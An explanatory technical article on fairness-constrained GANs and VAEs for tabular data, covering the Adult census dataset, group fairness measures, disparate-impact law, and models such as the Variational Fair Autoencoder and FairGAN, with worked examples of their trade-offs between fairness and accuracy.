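# Fairness-constrained GANs and VAEs for tabular data: what they enforce and what it costs

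## Biased tables, fairness measures and generative models

Fairness-constrained generative models learn from a table of records about people and produce an artificial table with similar contents, but with a weaker or absent link between a protected attribute, such as sex or race, and an outcome, such as income. Most build on either the generative adversarial network (GAN) or the variational autoencoder (VAE). Interest in artificial tables came partly from privacy concerns, since many real records are too sensitive to share. In *Synthetic Tabular Data*, Cormode, Maddock and colleagues (2025) describe synthetic rows as a popular substitute but warn that a table too close to its source can still leak private facts.

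Organisations train classifiers, programs that assign each row of a table a label such as "hire" or "reject", on records of their past decisions. If one group received a label more often than another in those records, the classifier tends to reproduce the gap. *FairGAN* (Xu et al., 2018) proposed generating a new table without the gap and training the classifier on that.

### The Adult table

Researchers have tested nearly all of these methods on one table, Adult, also known as Census Income. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) has 48,842 rows, one per person, with 14 descriptive columns, including age, education, occupation, marital status, weekly hours, race and sex, and a label for whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The repository's documentation gives the source only as the 1994 census database. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues matched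 the rows against government records and traced them to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 American households. They also counted more than 300 fairness papers that used the table. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) still uses it to illustrate its results.

About 24% of the people in Adult earned more than $50,000, but the share differs sharply by sex. *FAHT* (2019), which introduced a fairness-aware decision tree, reports a gap of 19.45 percentage points between men and women. Since the table has 32,650 men and 16,192 women, that means roughly 30% of men and 11% of women earned more than $50,000. Xu and Zhang report a gap of 19.89 points. The small discrepancy may arise because some researchers drop the 3,620 rows with missing values and others keep them. Either way, the parity gap in the data (the difference between two groups' rates of positive outcomes) is about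 20 points.

This gap, which Xu and Zhang call discrimination against women, is a difference between two averages, and the table can't show how much of it comes from unfair treatment by employers. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, found that sex in Adult is linked to education and working hours, both of which affect income.

Deleting the sex column doesn't solve the problem, because other columns carry the same information. In Adult, the "relationship" column gives the person's place in the household, and its values include "husband" and "wife". Any weight a classifier gives to "husband" therefore applies to men, even without a sex column. A column that stands in for a protected attribute in this way is called a proxy.

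Proxies add up. Xu and Zhang trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary, to predict sex from the other columns. They measured its balanced error rate, the average of the error rates on the two groups:

BER = ½ · [P(predicted female | male) + P(predicted male | female)]

Their classifier predicted sex correctly about 85% of the time, averaged over men and women (an error rate of 0.1538, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip). Deleting every column that helps the classifier would in principle prevent this, but in Adult those columns include education and hours worked, which also predict income. Le Quy and colleagues warn that removing all correlated columns can drastically reduce the data's usefulness. This motivates rewriting the columns instead.

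### Three measures of group fairness

The protected attribute is s (here 1 for men and 0 for women), the recorded outcome is y (1 for high income), and a classifier's prediction of y is ŷ. Three definitions of fairness recur throughout the field, and the formulas for them follow *FairGAN+* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2019).

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, asks for equal rates of positive predictions:

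P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0)

Equal opportunity asks for equal true positive rates. Among people who really do have high incomes, the classifier should recognise the same share of men as of women:

P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0)

Equalized odds requires that and equal false positive rates, so the equation must hold for both y = 0 and y = 1.

Suppose a classifier predicts income for 100 men and 100 women, with these invented results:

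| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High income, predicted high | 21 | 7 |
| High income, predicted low | 9 | 3 |
| Low income, predicted high | 14 | 9 |
| Low income, predicted low | 56 | 81 |

Demographic parity compares the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners. The classifier predicts "high" for 21 + 14 = 35 of the 100 men and 7 + 9 = 16 of the 100 women, so the parity gap in its predictions is 0.19. Equal opportunity considers only the actual high earners. The classifier finds 21 of 30 men and 7 of 10 women, 70% in both cases, so it satisfies equal opportunity exactly. It fails equalized odds because it wrongly labels 14 of 70 low-earning men as high earners (20%) but only 9 of 90 low-earning women (10%). Le Quy and colleagues measure equalized odds by adding the absolute differences between men and women in these two rates, which gives 0 + 0.10 = 0.10 here, on a scale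 from 0 to 2.

The recorded outcomes in the table also differ, with 30 high earners among the men and 10 among the women, a gap of 0.20. Demographic parity can be computed from a table without predictions by using y in place of ŷ. The other two measures can't, because without predictions there are no true or false positives. A paper that reports a parity gap may mean the gap in the synthetic data or the gap in a classifier's predictions, and a small gap in one doesn't guarantee a small gap in the other.

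The right measure depends on how much one trusts the labels. Demographic parity ignores them, as Le Quy and colleagues point out, so a classifier could satisfy it by picking men carefully and women at random. Equalized odds and equal opportunity treat the recorded outcomes as true, which is a problem if the concern is that past unfairness shaped them. The measures can also conflict. In the example, a perfect classifier would satisfy equalized odds but still leave a parity gap of 0.20, because the base rates differ. Causal notions of fairness, which concern whether changing a person's sex would change the outcome, form a separate family.

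### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Fairness papers borrow the terms disparate treatment and disparate impact from American employment law. An employer commits disparate treatment by discriminating against a person "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids. Disparate impact concerns practices that are neutral on their face but fall more harshly on one group. The Supreme Court recognised it in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), where the company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled that good intentions did not make the requirements lawful.

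*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, lays out the three steps that a disparate-impact claim now has. First, the worker must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer may then answer that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

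Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a rough first check. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. In the invented example the ratio is 16/35, or 0.46, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The shares of high earners in Adult give a ratio of 0.36, but this is only an illustration because earning a salary isn't a selection decision. The rule uses a ratio, while most of the generative-model papers use a difference, and the two can give different results. For example, rates of 10% and 5% fail the rule while rates of 80% and 75% pass, although the difference is 0.05 in both cases.

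The rule's legal standing is in doubt. In a June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers towards decisions based on race. It read disparate-impact law as covering only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) object that decades of Supreme Court decisions have found no such conflict with the Constitution. The National Law Review reported that the commission's regulatory agenda projected final withdrawal of its part of the guidelines in November 2026, effective in January 2027. Disparate-impact liability would remain, according to *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (Daily Report, 2026),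 because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991.

Computer scientists use the terms more loosely. Xu and Zhang say a decision involves disparate treatment if it uses the protected attribute explicitly, and disparate impact if it depends on proxies. Neither definition includes motive. This suits models, which have no motives, but an employer who deliberately picked a proxy to exclude women would be committing disparate treatment in the legal sense. A low balanced error rate, which Xu and Zhang take as a sign of disparate impact, therefore does not prove it in court, because it shows only that the other columns reveal a person's sex.

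### How a GAN and a VAE generate rows

A generative model estimates the probability distribution behind a table and then draws new rows from the estimate. In a GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, two neural networks do this between them. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a row. The discriminator D takes a row x and outputs the probability that it came from the real table. Training alternates between the two. One step adjusts D so that its output rises on real rows and falls on generated ones. The next step leaves D alone and adjusts G so that D's output on generated rows goes up. Both steps work on the same quantity, which D's training pushes up and G's pushes down:

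V(G, D) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E means an average, over real rows in the first term and over random inputs in the second. If D were always the best possible discriminator, minimising V would be equivalent to minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. When they are identical, the best D outputs ½ for every row.

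This scheme suits images, where every value is a number that can change slightly. Tables are harder because many columns are categories. The usual encoding gives each category its own position, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the rest, so "divorced" might become (0, 1, 0). Xu and Zhang turn Adult's columns into 57 numbers this way. G improves by following gradients, which show how small changes to its output would raise D's score, but no small change turns "divorced" into "widowed". Picking the category with the highest score makes the output jump, and between jumps the gradient is zero. Passing along the raw scores, say (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), restores the gradient but makes generated rows easy for D to detect, since real rows contain only zeros and ones.

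Xu and Zhang worked around this problem with a method from medGAN, an earlier model for discrete records. medGAN first trains an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each row to a short list of continuous numbers and a decoder network rebuilds the row from them. G then only has to produce the continuous numbers, and the decoder turns them into a row. Other models use the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores and sharpens them until they are nearly zeros and ones, while keeping a usable gradient.

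CTGAN, a widely used GAN for tables, addresses another problem, that rare categories hardly ever appear in training. As Challagundla, Dorodchi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation*, it picks a column and one of its values at each step and requires the generator to produce a matching row. For numerical columns with several peaks, CTGAN fits a mixture of bell curves and rescales each value relative to the curve it most probably belongs to.

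The Wasserstein GAN, which Martin Arjovsky, Soumith Chintala and Léon Bottou proposed in 2017, trains the generator to reduce the Wasserstein distance rather than the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose a table has one column, age, and every real person is 40 while every generated person is 60. The two distributions don't overlap, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum, log 2. If the generated age moves to 50, the divergence is still log 2, so the generator gets no signal that it has improved. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move and how far, so it falls from 20 to 10. Generated categories cause much the same problem, because they are fractions that never quite match the zeros and ones of real rows.

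In practice a network called the critic replaces the discriminator. It outputs an unrestricted score f(x) rather than a probability, and its training maximises

E[f(real row)] − E[f(generated row)]

subject to a limit on how steeply f may change from one row to a nearby one. Without the limit the critic could make the difference as large as it liked by multiplying its scores. The original paper enforced the limit by clipping the network's weights to a small range. Most later work adds a penalty whenever the critic's gradient departs from a length of 1. The usual benefit is steadier training, because the critic goes on supplying a gradient even when it separates real rows from generated ones easily.

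A VAE has no opponent. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced it in 2013, and its structure resembles the autoencoder above, with one difference. The encoder converts a row x into a mean and a spread for each of a few hidden numbers z, and the model draws z at random from that range before the decoder rebuilds the row. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. In the second, q(z | x) is the range that the encoder gives for this row, p(z) is a fixed bell curve, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, grows as the two differ more. Keeping them close makes it possible to generate new rows after training without the encoder, by drawing z from the bell curve and decoding it. Categories cause less trouble here because the decoder outputs a probability for each one, and the first term rises smoothly as the right category becomes more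 probable. The model doesn't need to pick a single category until training is over.

Neither design accounts for fairness. A GAN or VAE that models Adult well also reproduces its parity gap. When Xu and Zhang trained an ordinary GAN on the table, the gap in its output was 0.1798. The common way to reduce the gap is to add a term to the training objective that grows with the dependence on s, multiplied by a fairness weight λ. The model is trained only to imitate the data when λ is zero, and increasing λ makes the output fairer but less realistic.

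### Measuring what fairness costs

Cormode and colleagues distinguish two kinds of quality in a synthetic table. Fidelity is closeness to the real data, which one can measure by a statistical distance between the two tables or by comparing averages, frequencies and correlations. Utility is usefulness for a particular task, so the same table can have high utility for one task and low utility for another. Challagundla and colleagues note that a generator can match every column's frequencies and the correlations between pairs of columns and still break hard rules, such as one that a post must be dated later than the sign-in before it.

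A synthetic table with no parity gap can't have the same distribution as a source table with a gap of 0.2, so some loss of fidelity is intended.

The standard test of utility is to train on synthetic data and test on real data. A researcher holds out part of the real table, trains the generator on the rest, trains a classifier on the generator's output, and scores the classifier on the held-out rows. The researcher then compares this score with that of a second classifier, trained on real rows and scored on the same test set. Testing on synthetic rows instead would show little about utility, because a generator that produced simple, unrealistic people would make their incomes easy to predict. The same test also measures gaps in the classifier's predictions about real people, which are the fairness figures that matter most in practice.

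The real test labels still contain the original gap, so a classifier that satisfies demographic parity has to disagree with some of them. Within a group, the share of wrong predictions is at least the difference between the share predicted high and the share truly high. If the classifier labels 30.4% of men and 30.4% of women as high earners, it could in theory be right about every man, but it must be wrong about at least 19.5% of women. Women are a third of Adult, so that comes to about 6.4% of all rows, and any other common rate would produce more errors. Exact parity therefore caps accuracy on Adult at roughly 93.6%. Real classifiers don't get near that cap, so experiments are needed to find how much accuracy a given method has to lose.

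Those experiments need to be compared with a classifier that predicts low income for every row. According to the codebook that UCI distributes with the data, 76.07% of the rows are labeled low income, or 75.22% without the rows that have missing values, so this classifier is right about 76% of the time. It also satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds perfectly, because all its positive rates are zero for every group. A method with a tiny parity gap and 77% accuracy may therefore have learned almost nothing.

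Ding and colleagues found that logistic regression, a simple classifier, reaches 85% accuracy on Adult. That is only about nine points better than a useless model, so a fair generator that lowers accuracy from 85% to 82% loses a third of the gain. The usual test set has 16,281 rows, which leaves an uncertainty of about half a point either way around an accuracy of 85%, before counting the variation between training runs of the generator. Differences of a few tenths of a point between two methods therefore mean very little.

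Adult's $50,000 income threshold is also unusual. Ding and colleagues calculated that it fell at the 76th percentile of American incomes in 1994 but at the 89th percentile for women. Predicting "low" for every woman is therefore right about 89% of the time. Their logistic regression was 92.7% accurate on women, better than its overall accuracy, whereas models often do worse on disadvantaged groups. When they rebuilt the table with exact incomes and set the threshold near $25,000, close to the median, three established fairness methods lost much more accuracy in reaching demographic parity than at $50,000. Accuracy losses measured on Adult may therefore understate the losses the same methods would cause on a more evenly divided outcome.

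## Variational autoencoders that hide the protected attribute (2015 to 2023)

A VAE computes a set of hidden numbers z, called a code, for each row. The code can reveal a person's sex, and any classifier trained on the codes can then use it. In 2013, Richard Zemel and colleagues proposed training classifiers instead on a "fair representation", a recoding of each person that keeps the useful information and leaves out the protected attribute. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues built a VAE that produces such a representation in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015).

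### The Variational Fair Autoencoder

The basic change is to give the decoder s as a separate input. Training then maximises

E[log p(x | z, s)] − KL(q(z | x, s) ‖ p(z))

The second term penalizes the information that z carries about the row. Since the decoder already receives s, also storing sex in z would increase the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training tends to leave sex out of z.

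Louizos and colleagues warn that when income correlates with sex, removing sex from the code may make the code useless for predicting income, so they use two layers of code. Classifiers work from z₁, which the model treats as generated from the label y and a second code, z₂, that captures the variation y doesn't explain. A small classifier q(y | z₁) trains with the rest of the model, and an extra term in the training objective rewards it for predicting income correctly.

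That reward lets some of the protected information back in. High earners in Adult are mostly men, so a code that predicts income well also gives hints about sex. To counter this, the model adds a penalty called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart the men's codes and the women's codes lie:

MMD = average k(man, man) + average k(woman, woman) − 2 · average k(man, woman)

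Here k(a, b) = exp(−γ‖a − b‖²) is the similarity of two codes, which equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If both groups' codes follow the same distribution, a man's code is as similar to a woman's as to another man's, on average, and the terms cancel. With this choice of k and enough rows, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

Suppose the code is a single number, γ is 1, every man has the code 0, and half the women have −1 and half have +1. Both groups average 0, so a penalty on averages would be zero even though the codes reveal everyone's sex. The MMD is 1 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.77. Louizos and colleagues criticise Zemel's earlier method because its penalty compares only averages.

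The full objective is

E[log p(x | z₁, s)] − KL(q(z₂ | z₁, y) ‖ p(z₂)) + E[log p(z₁ | z₂, y) − log q(z₁ | x, s)] + α · E[log q(y | z₁)] − β · MMD

The second and third terms play the same role as the ordinary VAE's KL penalty, split across two layers. The weight α controls the importance of predicting income, and β is the fairness weight. The model is trained to make z₁ independent of s. If z₁ were exactly independent of s, every classifier that used only z₁ would satisfy demographic parity, because its inputs would have the same distribution for both groups.

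Louizos and colleagues plotted their results on Adult as a bar chart. Botros and Tomczak (2018), in *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder*, reran the model with the same network sizes and published the numbers:

| | Accuracy on income | Accuracy on sex, guessed from z₁ | Parity gap in predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance level | 75.0% | 67.0% | – |
| Without the MMD penalty | 82.0% | 66.1% | 0.054 |
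| With the MMD penalty | 81.3% | 67.4% | 0.025 |

The penalty halved the gap between the two groups' average predicted probabilities of a high income. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, which is close to the noise on a test set of this size. Logistic regression on the original columns reaches about 85%, so most of the accuracy loss comes from the rest of the model.

The middle column understates how much information about sex remains in the codes. Both versions score about 67%, which a classifier could get by always answering "man". But the classifier that produced the gap of 0.054 used only z₁, so z₁ must contain some information about sex. When one group is twice as large as the other, weak evidence rarely raises the probability of "woman" above one half, so accuracy hardly changes. The balanced error rate would have been a better test.

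The other datasets offer less evidence. On German, a table of 1,000 credit records, the penalty cut the gap from 0.027 to 0.006, but the model's accuracy was 72.7%, barely above the 71.1% from guessing. On a table of hospital patients, Louizos and colleagues found that every classifier seemed to predict "not admitted" for everyone. Their clearest sign that the codes still contain information about s comes from face photographs, where s was one of five lighting directions. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, identified the lighting 95% of the time from the original images and 44% of the time from the codes. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time if the five directions were equally common.

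Computing the MMD also requires each row's group. When Botros and Tomczak hid s for 95% of the rows in Adult, the gap was 0.081 with the MMD penalty and 0.056 with a penalty on the mutual information between code and group (how much knowing one reveals about the other). The mutual information penalty also gave slightly better accuracy.

### Why the noise in the code matters

Louizos and colleagues gave their classifiers a code sampled from the encoder's distribution for each row, rather than the distribution's mean, because they found that the noise helped to hide s. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel et al., 2024) gives a theoretical reason. If a deterministic encoder always gives different rows different codes, each code identifies its row, so anything the row reveals about s can in principle be recovered from the code. Training can make this harder but can't remove the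 information. The theorem doesn't apply to a VAE because its noise makes the codes of different rows overlap.

Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods, including the Variational Fair Autoencoder, by searching automatically for a classifier that could recover the protected attribute s. They concluded that methods without randomness or coarse rounding have serious trouble removing s, even when they look fair at first.

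Even with random encoding, a code that hides sex among one year's university applicants may reveal it among the next year's, because the mix of applicants changes. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) argues that nobody can guarantee a representation's fairness without access to the data it will be used on.

### From a fair code to a fair table

A fair representation is a set of codes, not a synthetic table. For Adult, z₁ consists of 50 unnamed numbers, and a classifier trained on them can judge a new person only after the encoder has processed that person's record, which in this model must include s. Cerrato and colleagues think such codes are best used when a trusted regulator who is allowed to see s encodes the records and passes on only the codes.

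Generating rows with readable columns requires running the decoder, which needs a value of s. Under the model's generative process, one would draw an income label y and a code z₂, turn them into z₁, draw s separately, and decode z₁ and s into the remaining columns. Income and sex are then independent in the new table, so the parity gap in the data is zero, but the other columns still depend on sex. A decoder trained on Adult can learn to write "husband" for a married man and "wife" for a married woman, which puts proxies for sex back into the data.

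Using the same s for every row would avoid this, but the table would then contain only men or only women. Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) proposed a neutral value in *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*. Their decoder receives s as (1, 0) or (0, 1) during training, and afterwards they replace it with (0, 0). That input never occurs in training, so nothing guarantees that the resulting rows are realistic. They argue that invertible networks, which can reconstruct the data exactly from the code, suit the task better than VAEs. Decoding lets people check what the model removed. In their face photographs, skin tone sometimes changed along with gender, which nobody would notice from the codes alone.

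### Choosing the attributes afterwards

The Variational Fair Autoencoder hides whichever attribute its designers picked before training. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, wanted one model that could hide sex for one task, and race and age for another. Their Flexibly Fair VAE splits the code into a general part z and a part b with one number for each protected attribute. With a for the list of protected attributes, it maximises

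E[log p(x | z, b) + α · log p(a | b)] − γ · KL(q(z, b) ‖ q(z) · ∏ q(bⱼ)) − KL(q(z, b | x) ‖ p(z, b))

The α term rewards each bⱼ for predicting its own attribute. The γ term is zero only when z and all the bⱼ are independent of one another. A second network estimates it by learning to distinguish real codes from codes whose parts have been shuffled between people. After training, a user can remove sex from the code by deleting its number or replacing it with noise, and can delete several numbers to protect a combination such as older women. The encoder takes only x as input, so new people don't have to state their protected attributes.

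The model enforces independence between z and b, and so only indirectly between z and the attributes themselves. If the number for sex captures only part of what the other columns reveal about sex, the rest of that information can stay in z. When attributes are correlated, the α and γ terms also conflict, because the α term pushes their numbers to be correlated while the γ term pushes them to be independent.

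In artificial images in which shape and position were correlated, the model removed almost all of the parity gap with very little loss of accuracy, while the competing VAEs couldn't reduce it by more than about 0.05. It did less well on real data. Creager and colleagues used a table of 1,994 American neighbourhoods to predict violent crime, protecting three correlated attributes: the share of Black residents, Black residents' income and the share of people with poor English. Their model was generally more accurate than the others at a given gap, but not for every combination of attributes. On photographs of celebrities, it found no solution with a small gap for some subgroups.

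These experiments tested classifiers trained on the codes. To generate rows, the decoder needs a value for each deleted number. If those values were random noise, the rows would still contain proxies for sex, but the proxies would be random and unrelated to the parts of the row that come from z.

### Modelling the bias

*Fairness through Causal Awareness* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2019) also keeps a hidden code Z independent of the protected attribute A, but uses it to estimate how much A influenced past decisions and outcomes. The model describes a person by features X, a treatment T (such as a medicine) and an outcome Y. It assumes that Z and A arise separately, that X and T each depend on both, and that Y depends on Z, A and T.

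Z and A are therefore independent by assumption, and no penalty such as the MMD enforces this independence on the encoder's codes. Since A influences every other column, rows sampled from the model would reproduce the historical bias. To measure that bias, the researchers keep a person's Z, set A to 0 and then to 1, and compare the model's predicted outcomes.

Real data can't confirm such estimates, since nobody observes the same person with two races. Madras and colleagues therefore took records from a trial of special care for premature babies, with the mother's race as A, and simulated the treatments and outcomes. Their error in estimating the effect of race on the outcome was 2.78, compared with 3.04 for a causal VAE that treated race as an ordinary feature and 3.28 for a plain neural network. The hidden cause was birth weight, and when they removed the two features most closely related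 to it, their error rose to 3.95. The method thus depends on the recorded columns containing enough information about the causes missing from the table. Decoding everyone with the same value of A would remove the direct influence of race from the table, but only if the estimated effects are right.

### Generators that work on the codes

In *Fair Latent Deep Generative Models (FLDGMs) for Syntax-Agnostic and Fair Synthetic Data* (2023), Ramachandranpillai, Sikder and Heintz present a method for generating tables. They first train a VAE with a penalty on the distance correlation between the latent code z and the protected attribute s, a measure of dependence that is zero only when the two are independent. They then train a GAN or a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into data step by step, to produce new codes, and the VAE's decoder converts those codes into rows. The generator handles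 only continuous numbers, which avoids the difficulty that GANs have with categories. Fairness training ends before the generator's training begins.

Their fairness theorem covers the generated codes, but the decoder receives the protected attribute s again and also generates the income column. The model of Louizos and colleagues instead draws the label y independently of s. Because the decoder is trained to reconstruct real rows, in which men have higher incomes on average, it can restore the income gap that the codes lack.

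The reported results show no sign of that. A random forest trained on rows from the diffusion version and tested on real rows from Adult had a parity gap of 0.000, compared with 0.180 for one trained on real data. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.787, compared with 0.807.

Other figures for the same experiment make the zero gap weak evidence that the decoder stayed fair. One GAN version had a recall (the share of positive cases found) of 0.998 and a precision (the share of positive predictions that were right) of 0.762. If "positive" means high income, and the usual 24% of people are high earners, those figures imply an AUROC of about 0.90 or more, but the reported value is 0.762. If it means low income, the classifier labelled nearly everyone a low earner, which would give a precision of about 0.76 and a parity gap near zero even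 if it had learned nothing. But this second reading doesn't fit the ordinary Wasserstein GAN, whose precision of 0.683 is too low. The scores may come from differently prepared data, since Ramachandranpillai and colleagues copied competitors' results from another paper and describe Adult as having over 65,000 rows, not 48,842.

In *Reprogramming FairGANs with Variational Auto-Encoders*, Nobile, Santin and colleagues (2022) apply the fairness constraint to the decoder's output. They wanted to adapt an existing model to new data without retraining all of it. They train an ordinary VAE with no fairness term, freeze its decoder, and train a new encoder in front of it using two discriminators. One classifies rows as real or decoded, and the other, an idea taken from FairGAN, predicts the protected attribute s from the decoded rows. The target is independence between the decoded columns and s,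 so the encoder is penalized for any proxy for s that the decoder reintroduces.

The frozen decoder was hard to steer. Nobile and colleagues used a table of criminal risk scores and a table of job candidates, and counted the fairness constraint as met when the second discriminator's accuracy was close to 50%. No setting achieved this when the old and new data came from the same table. Accuracy did get close to 50% when they moved from one table to the other, which they call counter-intuitive and attribute to the experiments being preliminary. Accuracy near 50% is also an unreliable target when the groups differ in size, because always guessing the larger group would score above 50%.

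## FairGAN (2018): a second discriminator for group membership

FairGAN applies its fairness constraint to the generated rows rather than to a latent representation. Xu et al. present it as the first GAN built to generate fair data. It adds a second discriminator that predicts, without seeing the sex column, whether a generated row belongs to a man or a woman. The generator is trained to make that prediction fail.

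*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey, 2015) used a similar idea before FairGAN. Its encoder turns a person's record into a code. One network rebuilds the record from the code, another predicts the outcome, and a third, the adversary, predicts the protected attribute. Training adjusts the encoder to make the first two networks more accurate and the adversary less accurate. FairGAN applies the same kind of adversary to the rows of a table, which people can read and publish.

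### Four requirements

FairGAN sets four goals for a generated table. The table should preserve the general relationship between the columns and the outcome (data utility), and the outcome shouldn't depend on the protected attribute (data fairness). Classifiers trained on the table should predict real people's outcomes accurately (classification utility) and without a parity gap (classification fairness). Fairness here always means demographic parity, and the paper leaves equalized odds and equal opportunity to future work.

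Data fairness doesn't guarantee classification fairness. Shuffling the sex column in the Adult dataset would close the parity gap in the data, but a classifier would still favour men because of proxies such as "husband".

### The generator and its two judges

Before adversarial training, FairGAN trains an autoencoder, as medGAN does, to compress and rebuild rows of data. On Adult, it trains the autoencoder for 200 epochs (passes through the data). FairGAN then attaches the decoder to the end of the generator.

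To make a row, FairGAN first draws the person's sex s in the same proportions as the real data, so about two-thirds of the rows are men. The generator takes s and a list of random numbers z and produces a short code, which the decoder turns into an income label y and the remaining columns x. Because s is already set, the generator learns only what the rest of the row should look like for a man or a woman.

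The first discriminator, D1, judges realism. It reads x, y and s together, so it can object to a woman's row that would be realistic only for a man. The second, D2, reads x and y from generated rows only and estimates the probability that the row is a man's. The two combine in one objective, which the discriminators try to raise and the generator tries to lower:

V = V1 + λ · V2

V1 = E[log D1(real x, y, s)] + E[log(1 − D1(generated x, y, s))]

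V2 = E[log D2(generated man's x, y)] + E[log(1 − D2(generated woman's x, y))]

Only D1 and the generator train for the first 2,000 epochs, and D2 is added for another 2,000. Each step of this second phase updates D1, then the generator against D1, then D2, then the generator against D2. The decoder continues to train with the generator because it learned to produce rows from biased records and could otherwise reintroduce the bias.

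D2 imposes a much stricter condition than demographic parity. If D2 could never beat chance, every column, not only income, would have the same distribution for generated men and women. In Adult that includes the "relationship" column, so husbands would be as common among the women as among the men. D1, which sees each row's sex, would reject the female husbands as unrealistic. The fairness weight λ sets how strongly the generator is trained to fool D2 relative to D1.

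### Why some of the gap remains

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminators have simple formulas. An expression of the form a·log t + b·log(1 − t) is largest at t = a/(a + b), so the best D2 outputs

D2(x, y) = P(x, y | man) / [P(x, y | man) + P(x, y | woman)]

where P is the generator's distribution. If a particular row is twice as common among generated men as among generated women, the output is 2/3. The best D1 compares real and generated rows in the same way. Substituting both formulas into V leaves

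V = 2 · JSD(real ‖ generated) + 2λ · JSD(generated men ‖ generated women) − (1 + λ) · log 4

where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Xu and Zhang print the constant as (2 + λ) · log 4, but this slip has no effect on which generator is best.

The two divergences can't both be zero if the real data are biased. When the first is zero, generated men have the same distribution as real men, and generated women the same as real women, so the second equals the divergence between real men and real women, which is greater than zero. The best generator is therefore a compromise between the two.

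No finite λ therefore closes the gap completely. If a generator already gives men and women identical distributions, adding back a small difference in the direction of the real data lowers the first divergence roughly in proportion to that difference and raises the second in proportion to its square. If the difference is small enough, the gain outweighs the penalty however large λ is.

### A table with only sex and income

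How large should the remaining gap be? The following rough calculation isn't in the paper, and it ignores every column except sex and income. Let π1 and π0 be the shares of men and women, p1 and p0 their real rates of high income, and q1 and q0 the generated rates. When two rates are close, the divergence between them is roughly proportional to the square of their difference, so the generator approximately minimises

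π1(q1 − p1)² + π0(q0 − p0)² + λ(q1 − q0)²

The first two terms come from D1, which sees the groups in their real proportions. The third comes from D2. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

q1 = p1 − λ(q1 − q0)/π1

q0 = p0 + λ(q1 − q0)/π0

Subtracting the second line from the first, and using the fact that π1 + π0 = 1, gives

remaining gap = original gap / (1 + λ/(π1π0))

In Adult, π1π0 is about 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.22. With λ = 1, Xu and Zhang's setting, the small-gap approximation predicts that the original gap of 0.1989 shrinks by a factor of about 5.5, to 0.036. Solving the same problem numerically without that approximation gives about 0.038. The measured gap reported in FairGAN's table is 0.0411 ± 0.0295.

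The agreement is partly luck. One standard deviation either way spans about 0.01 to 0.07, the real model has to fit many other columns, and its training may not reach the optimum. The formula is more useful for showing how the gap should respond to λ. It gives 0.061 at λ = 0.5, 0.020 at λ = 2 and 0.008 at λ = 5, so most of the reduction happens at small values of λ.

With λ = 1, the women's rate of high income rises from about 11% to 22%, while the men's falls from about 31% to 26%. The women's rate changes more because women make up only a third of the table, so altering their rows reduces realism less.

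### Why shuffling the protected attribute fails

The FairGAN paper compares its method with two simpler ones. NaïveFairGAN-I trains an ordinary GAN on x and y alone, then labels the rows "man" or "woman" at random, in the real proportions. NaïveFairGAN-II has two discriminators, like FairGAN, but its D1 doesn't see s, so the two discriminators no longer conflict. D1 only tests whether all the rows taken together look real, so the generator can give both groups the same mixture of real men and real women, which has the same effect as shuffling the sex column.

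A toy table has one column, x, and two groups of equal size. In the first group x follows a bell curve centred on 1, and in the second a bell curve centred on 3, so x nearly determines the group. Both naive methods reproduce the two humps, but each group gets both in similar proportions. In the data FairGAN generates, each group has roughly a single bell curve, and the two means are similar.

Suppose the table also had an outcome that was positive whenever x exceeded 2. The naive tables would have no parity gap, because about half of each generated group lies above 2. A classifier trained on them would learn the rule "x above 2". Applied to real people, that rule would select nearly everyone in the second group and hardly anyone in the first. A classifier that doesn't use s learns only from the combined rows, which the naive methods barely change.

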